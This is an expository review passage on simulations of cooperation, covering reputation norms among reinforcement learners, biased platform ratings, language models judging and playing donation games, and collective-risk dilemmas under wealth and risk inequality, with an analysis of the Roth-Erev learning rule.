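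Tipping also appears in a different model. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, where cooperating raised an agent's reputation and defecting lowered it. Near a critical level of temptation to defect, runs with identical settings ended in either full defection or about 80% cooperation, depending on the random start. These agents were less selfish than Santos's, since those in reputable neighbourhoods counted their neighbours' payoffs as partly their own.

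### When agents learn how to judge

In all these simulations the researchers chose the norm. Anastassacos and colleagues also let agents learn which reputations to assign, which is harder because judging others brings no direct reward. Without intervention, the agents learned to defect. Cooperation reached 80% when half the population were fixed as discriminators and the copy-based reward was added. About three quarters of the time, the agents settled on Image Scoring rather than Stern Judging.

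Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, went further with 400 agents on a grid, each playing with four neighbours. Every agent trains one neural network to choose its acts and another to rate its neighbours. Two of their test games are donation games in other units, with b/c of 11 and about 4.3:

| | b/c = 11 | b/c ≈ 4.3 |
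|---|---|---|
| **No reputations** | 0% | 0% |
| **Learned ratings, used only as information** | 95% | 0% |
| **Learned ratings that also change rewards** | 100% | 98% |

The result in the last row relies on agents caring about their own rating, which is built into the method, although they do learn whom to rate well. In the standard version, an agent with the worst possible reputation counts only 60% of its earnings as reward, while one with a perfect reputation counts all of them. In a slightly harsher game, cooperation falls from 82% to 35% when 10% of the agents lack this concern for their rating, and disappears when 30% lack it.

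In that harsher game, Ren and colleagues also tried fixed norms. Image Scoring produced 80% cooperation, almost as much as the learned ratings, while Simple Standing produced 52% and Stern Judging none. The game probably explains why Stern Judging, the norm Santos favours, failed. Each agent chooses a single act for all four neighbours, so it can't help a good neighbour and refuse a bad one in the same round, as Stern Judging requires. The learned ratings also resemble Image Scoring, with high marks for cooperators and marks near zero for defectors. So in both studies, agents that learned how to judge ended up looking mainly at the act itself.

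Simulated learners may not all learn the same norm. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), ten agents that all interacted with one another converged on one norm. On a network with a few well-connected hubs, the hubs and the peripheral agents learned different norms.

### Biased ratings on platforms

On commercial platforms, customers judge the providers, and their ratings can be prejudiced. Smit and Santos (2026), in *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, modelled what a platform can do about this. The model has twenty providers from a dominant group and twenty from a marginalised one, who choose between high and low effort. Smit and Santos went back to imitation for this study, so providers copy more successful members of their own group. A job pays 1.2 and high effort costs 1, so margins are tight.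 Customers rate the latest job good or bad, but sometimes give a marginalised provider a bad rating for good work. The platform decides how many places in each list of search results go to providers with good ratings, and how many of those places to reserve for the marginalised group.

When each search showed ten results and 30% of the marginalised group's good work was rated bad, reserving five places for well-rated providers led only the dominant group to make an effort. The marginalised providers gave up, probably because a good rating was too hard to keep and brought them too little. Filling all ten places with well-rated providers made effort worthwhile for both groups. But past a certain point, favouring good ratings improves service while shifting work away from the marginalised group.

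Reserving places for well-rated marginalised providers nearly removes this conflict. In lists of twenty, the fairest number of reserved places rose from three to nine as the rate of unfair ratings rose from 15% to 50%, and the quality of service hardly changed. Customers lost out only when the platform reserved very many places despite little bias, because dominant providers then had little reason to make an effort. Even a platform with only a vague idea of the bias did better by reserving some places than none. Smit and Santos assume that customers can't see a provider's group when they choose, but acknowledge that customers on real platforms often can.

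### Tests with language models

Researchers have tested these norms on language models, mostly by asking the models to judge rather than to play. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, a study from Santos's group, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person, and asked whether the first person deserved a good reputation. Nearly all the models approved of helping people with good reputations and disapproved of refusing them. They differed when the recipient had a bad reputation, where most fell between Image Scoring and Simple Standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging. Nearly all the models also judged people differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, although they had not been asked to consider either.

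Pires and colleagues then simulated imitators who were judged in these ways. With public reputations and b/c = 5, cooperation was about 96% under norms close to Stern Judging, 75% near Simple Standing, 51% near Image Scoring and 24% near Shunning. With private reputations, the Llama model's norm produced almost no cooperation. When they told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards Image Scoring, which would lower cooperation where reputations are public but is safer where they are private. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) extends this kind of test to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judge actions in three-player games.

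*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in the donation game. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff and never paired the same two agents twice. In games with no fixed end, the four reasoning models never helped anyone when they had no information about how others had behaved. Once recipients could broadcast a message about each donor, the same four models helped in 69% to 100% of encounters. If the game had a known last round, reasoning models mostly refused to help even with these messages, as game theory predicts.

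The messages worked better than the good-or-bad labels used in Santos's models. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 without saying which meant good, cooperation dropped sharply. Several language models still did worse than with full messages after the researchers explained the labels. The language models thus had the same problem as the Q-learners of Anastassacos and colleagues, which also had to arrive at a shared meaning for a label.

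Zhu and colleagues let the agents judge one another as they saw fit. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation among language models, also shows each player the others' past behaviour and lets it draw its own conclusions. None of these studies had language models play under reputations assigned by Stern Judging, which would be the direct counterpart of Smit and Santos's experiment.

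## Simulated learners facing a shared risk with unequal wealth and exposure

Reputation works because agents can help some partners and refuse others. A group trying to prevent a flood or an epidemic often can't be so selective, because its success protects free riders as well as contributors. Researchers study this problem with the collective-risk dilemma, a threshold game that Santos had already used to study how players choose partners in groups of humans and robots. In 2021 and 2022 Ramona Merhej, working in Lisbon and Paris, led a series of simulations with Santos, Francisco Melo and Francisco C. Santos to study what happens when the players are unequal.

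### The game and the learning rule

The simulations have 200 agents with an average wealth of 1, who play in random groups of six. Each agent contributes either 10% of its wealth or nothing. The threshold is 0.3, the sum of three average contributions. Only if a group falls short of it can a disaster strike, which happens with probability r and takes 70% of what each agent has left. With r = 0.5, a group that contributes nothing loses 35% of its wealth on average, while a group in which everyone contributes loses 10%. But an agent does best when others reach the threshold without its contribution.

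Payoffs are changes in the logarithm of wealth, so losing a given percentage of wealth lowers the payoff equally for rich and poor. Payoffs are never positive. Contributing lowers the payoff by 0.105, and a disaster lowers it by another 1.204.

The agents use Roth-Erev learning, in which each action has a propensity q that its payoffs raise or lower and that fades with time. After each game an agent updates both propensities:

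q(chosen action) ← (1 − φ) · q(chosen action) + payoff

q(other action) ← (1 − φ) · q(other action)

The forgetting rate φ is 0.001. Agents choose each action with probability proportional to exp(q), as in softmax exploration. Merhej and her co-authors chose this learning rule because Alvin Roth and Ido Erev showed in 1995 that it describes human learning in experimental games fairly well.

### When a few agents hold half the wealth

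*Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners under Wealth Inequality and Collective Risks* (Merhej, Santos and colleagues, 2021) simulates a population in which a fifth of the agents hold half the wealth. Each rich agent has 2.5 and each poor agent 0.625. A rich agent's contribution covers 83% of the threshold and a poor agent's about 20%, so one rich and one poor contributor are enough to reach it. A group with no rich members needs five of its six agents to contribute.

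At r = 0.3, the poor agents learned to contribute 41% of the time. A quarter of all groups are all-poor, and at that contribution rate only about 4.5% of these groups reach the threshold. Six agents of average wealth who contributed as often would succeed 48% of the time, because they need only three contributors.

The unequal population fails more often because its money is unevenly spread across groups. It doesn't give less overall, since the rich contribute more often than agents in an equal population and the poor less often. In an example from Merhej and colleagues, every agent contributes 62% of the time. An equal population then reaches the threshold in 85% of its groups and an unequal one in 63%, so the failure rate more than doubles although total contributions are the same. Merhej and colleagues also calculate that all-poor groups lower overall success by 24 percentage points. This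 estimate is too high because it assumes that these groups would otherwise always succeed, even though equal groups sometimes fail too.

In *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality and Diversity*, Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022) examined the effects on wealth. The poor suffered nearly all the additional losses, so the gap between rich and poor widened, most of all when disasters were likely.

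In large groups the effect of inequality reverses. With r = 0.3 and a threshold that grows with the group, equal populations succeeded 85% of the time in pairs but only about 40% in groups of twenty. Unequal populations stayed near 50% at every group size, so they did worse than equal ones in small groups and better in large ones. Equal pairs were still the best arrangement found. One explanation for the reversal is that all-poor groups become less common as groups grow, falling from over 60% of pairs to about 11% of groups of ten. Merhej and colleagues add that a few rich agents make coordination easier. Chance probably helps as well. In large equal groups slightly fewer than half the agents contribute, but the threshold requires half, so a group succeeds only when it happens to include more contributors than average. Contributions that differ in size make totals vary more, which would help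 more groups reach the threshold by chance.

### Misjudged risk and real exposure

Agents can also differ in the risk they face or in the risk they think they face. In the simulations of misjudged risk, disasters are equally likely for everyone, but half the agents believe the probability is r − δ and the other half believe it is r + δ. The agents learn as if disasters came as often as they believe, and Merhej and colleagues then evaluate the outcome at the true risk. The agents never correct their beliefs from experience, which is a strong assumption for a game they play tens of thousands of times.

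Small errors made little difference when r was 0.3 or more. At r = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the optimists thought there was no risk and contributed 3% of the time, while the pessimists contributed about 45%. But success rates for the two types differed by only about ten percentage points, because most groups contained both. Larger errors lowered success and left everyone poorer, even though beliefs were still right on average. The two types lost about equally, the pessimists by contributing more and the optimists by suffering more disasters.

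That balance broke down when agents mostly met others who shared their view of the risk. Each type contributed about as often as before, but the pessimists now benefited from one another's contributions while the optimists suffered from one another's failure to contribute, so the pessimists became relatively richer. Segregation by belief therefore had a similar effect to segregation by wealth, where all-poor groups cause most of the failures.

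In Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022), *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Risk Diversity and Financial Incentives*, the agents' actual risks differ. When their group fails, half the agents face a disaster with probability r + δ and the other half with probability r − δ. In a workshop version, *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022) point out that agents learn to behave the same way whether the difference in risk is real or imagined, but the consequences of failure differ.

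When all agents faced the same risk (r = 0.5), groups reached the threshold 80% of the time. When half the agents faced certain disaster and the other half faced no risk, success fell to 27%. The safe agents almost never contributed, and the exposed agents contributed 58% of the time, about as often as agents did when risk was equal. As a result, groups averaged fewer than two of the three contributors they needed.

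More frequent success didn't always leave groups better off, though. For δ up to 0.4, total wealth after the game stayed roughly constant as success fell, because the safe agents kept what they would have contributed and suffered fewer disasters. When the risk rose for everyone, groups succeeded more often but ended up poorer, because contributions didn't rise enough to offset the greater danger.

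### Paying the safe to contribute

Merhej and colleagues then let the exposed agents pay the safe ones. Whenever a group reaches the threshold, each exposed agent pays 20% of its initial wealth into a pot, and the safe agents who contributed divide it equally. They tested this in the extreme case where half the agents face certain disaster and half face none:

| | Without payments | With payments |
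|---|---|---|
| **Groups reaching the threshold** | 27% | 96% |
| **How often exposed agents contribute** | 58% | about 50% |
| **How often safe agents contribute** | almost never | almost always |
| **Wealth kept by exposed agents** | 49% | 72% |
| **Wealth kept by safe agents** | 100% | 109% |
| **Wealth kept overall** | 74% | 90% |

Both classes gain, and the population succeeds more often than one in which everyone faces the same risk. But the safe agents don't profit in every group. Each safe agent contributes 10% and receives 20% in a group of three exposed and three safe agents, but receives only 4% in a group of one exposed and five safe agents.

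Merhej and colleagues imposed these payments as an agreement already in place, so the agents did not learn to make them. An exposed agent that could refuse would keep its 20% as long as the others paid, so the payments create another social dilemma, which the simulation leaves out. The test case was also the most favourable one, because safe agents had no reason of their own to contribute and total wealth had clearly dropped only at this level of difference. Merhej and colleagues did not test how much payments would achieve when the safe agents face some risk.

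### Do the learners escape universal defection?

If nobody else contributes, an agent of average wealth can't reach the threshold alone, so universal defection is a Nash equilibrium. The learners never settled there, even when they started with a stronger preference for defecting. Merhej and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning in large populations seems to help agents escape this equilibrium. They also found that any single agent could have earned more by always defecting. They suggest that agents can't detect this gain because so many others are changing their behaviour at the same time.

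The learning rule itself suggests a simpler explanation. Let x be the probability that an agent contributes, and let L(C) and L(D) be its average losses per game when it contributes and when it defects. The propensity for contributing fades by a fraction φ per game, and with probability x it also drops by L(C). These effects balance at

q(C) = −x · L(C)/φ

and likewise q(D) = −(1 − x) · L(D)/φ. A propensity therefore settles at the action's probability times its average payoff, divided by φ. Putting both into the softmax formula gives

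ln(x/(1 − x)) = [(1 − x) · L(D) − x · L(C)]/φ

With φ = 0.001, the bracket is multiplied by 1,000. For x to lie anywhere between 1% and 99%, the bracket has to be smaller than 0.005 in size, which is tiny beside losses of 0.1 or more. The agents therefore roughly equalise probability times loss across the two actions:

x ≈ L(D)/[L(C) + L(D)]

These agents contribute a third of the time even when contributing costs them twice as much as defecting. An agent that chose the better action would always contribute if L(C) were smaller than L(D) and never if it were larger.

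Since each agent's losses depend on how often the others contribute, the calculation has to find rates that are consistent with one another. The results are close to the rates in the simulations:

| Agents | Calculated rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents who think there is no risk** | 3% | 3% |
| **Equal agents, r = 0.5** | 56% | about 60% |
| **Exposed agents when the other half are safe** | 58% | 58% |
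| **Poor agents, r = 0.3** | 42% | 41% |

The first row requires the full equation, because L(D) is zero and the approximation would give 0%.

Suppose one such learner joins a population of permanent defectors at r = 0.5. Its contribution can't prevent anything. It loses an average of 0.602 per game by defecting and 0.707 by contributing, yet under this rule it contributes 46% of the time. Losses from defecting lower its propensity to defect until it tries contributing, which brings losses too. A Q-learner that explored very little would almost always defect here, because it compares the average payoffs of the two actions. The escape from universal defection may therefore be a feature of Roth-Erev learning in a game with only losses, rather than of large populations or reinforcement learning in general. Adding a constant to every payoff to turn all losses into gains would leave the incentives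 unchanged, but the agents would then tend to settle on whichever action first gained a higher propensity.

The same caution applies to the poor agents. At r = 0.3, agents whose contributions never made any difference would still contribute about 40% of the time under this rule, so the observed 41% is weak evidence that poor agents learned the value of contributing. The damage from inequality doesn't depend on the learning rule, because all-poor groups need five contributors however their members learn. The effect of the payments also depends less on the rule, because they make contributing more profitable for safe agents in most groups.

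### Imitators and people

In evolutionary models, wealth inequality isn't always harmful. Vítor Vasconcelos, Francisco Santos, Pacheco and Levin found in *Climate Policies under Wealth Inequality* (2014) that inequality can help groups avoid disaster if rich and poor imitate each other, but is harmful if agents mainly imitate their own class. Merhej's agents don't imitate anyone, which may be why they don't benefit from inequality. In the evolutionary model in *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (Pacheco and Santos, 2024), the risk falls as more groups succeed. Rich countries cooperated most of the time and poor ones less, much as Merhej's learners did. In the model in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018), also evolutionary, players with unequal wealth contributed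 more than players with equal wealth did when their risks also differed.

Inequality can also do harm in evolutionary models, as Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) found in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*. They study a repeated donation game between two players who pay the same cost c, where the powerful player can give (1 + α)b and the weaker one only (1 − α)b. Cooperation based on returning favours is stable only if the probability w of another round is high enough:

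w > c/[(1 − α)b]

With b = 3 and c = 1, equal partners need w above one third to keep cooperating. At α = 0.5, w must be above two thirds, and once α reaches two thirds, no amount of repetition is enough. The powerful player is the one with a reason to stop cooperating, because it receives less in return.

Experiments with people partly support the simulation results. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk dilemma in 2008 and found that half of their groups reached the target when the risk of loss was high, but groups generally failed when it was low. Merhej's simulated learners also succeeded more often at higher risk.

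*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011) added inequality. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues gave each of 240 students €40 and put them in groups of six that had to collect €120 over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing everything they had left. A computer set the contributions for the first three rounds, taking €2 per round from everyone in equal groups, and €4 per round from half the members and nothing from the rest in unequal groups. Five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal ones. When players could announce their intended contributions, the figures rose to seven and six.

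Merhej and her co-authors cite this experiment as agreeing with their simulations, and its result does point the same way. But there were so few groups that the unequal ones would have had two or fewer of the seven successes about 17% of the time even if inequality made no difference. The cause must also be different, because every unequal group had three richer and three poorer members, so the all-poor groups that cause most of the harm in the simulations could not occur. Among the students, success depended on whether the richer players made up for the unequal start. In successful groups, rich and poor had each paid about €20 by the end, while in failing groups the poor had paid €18.17 and the rich €12.83.

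People don't always divide the burden as the learners do. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a later experiment with the same kind of game, in which participants with less money contributed more than richer ones, sometimes twice as much.

The strongest evidence that thresholds matter is an experiment with more than 1,600 participants, reported in Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*. When groups received a fixed reward for reaching a threshold, unequal endowments lowered their total payoff. When the reward grew in proportion to contributions, groups did best if the more productive members had larger endowments.
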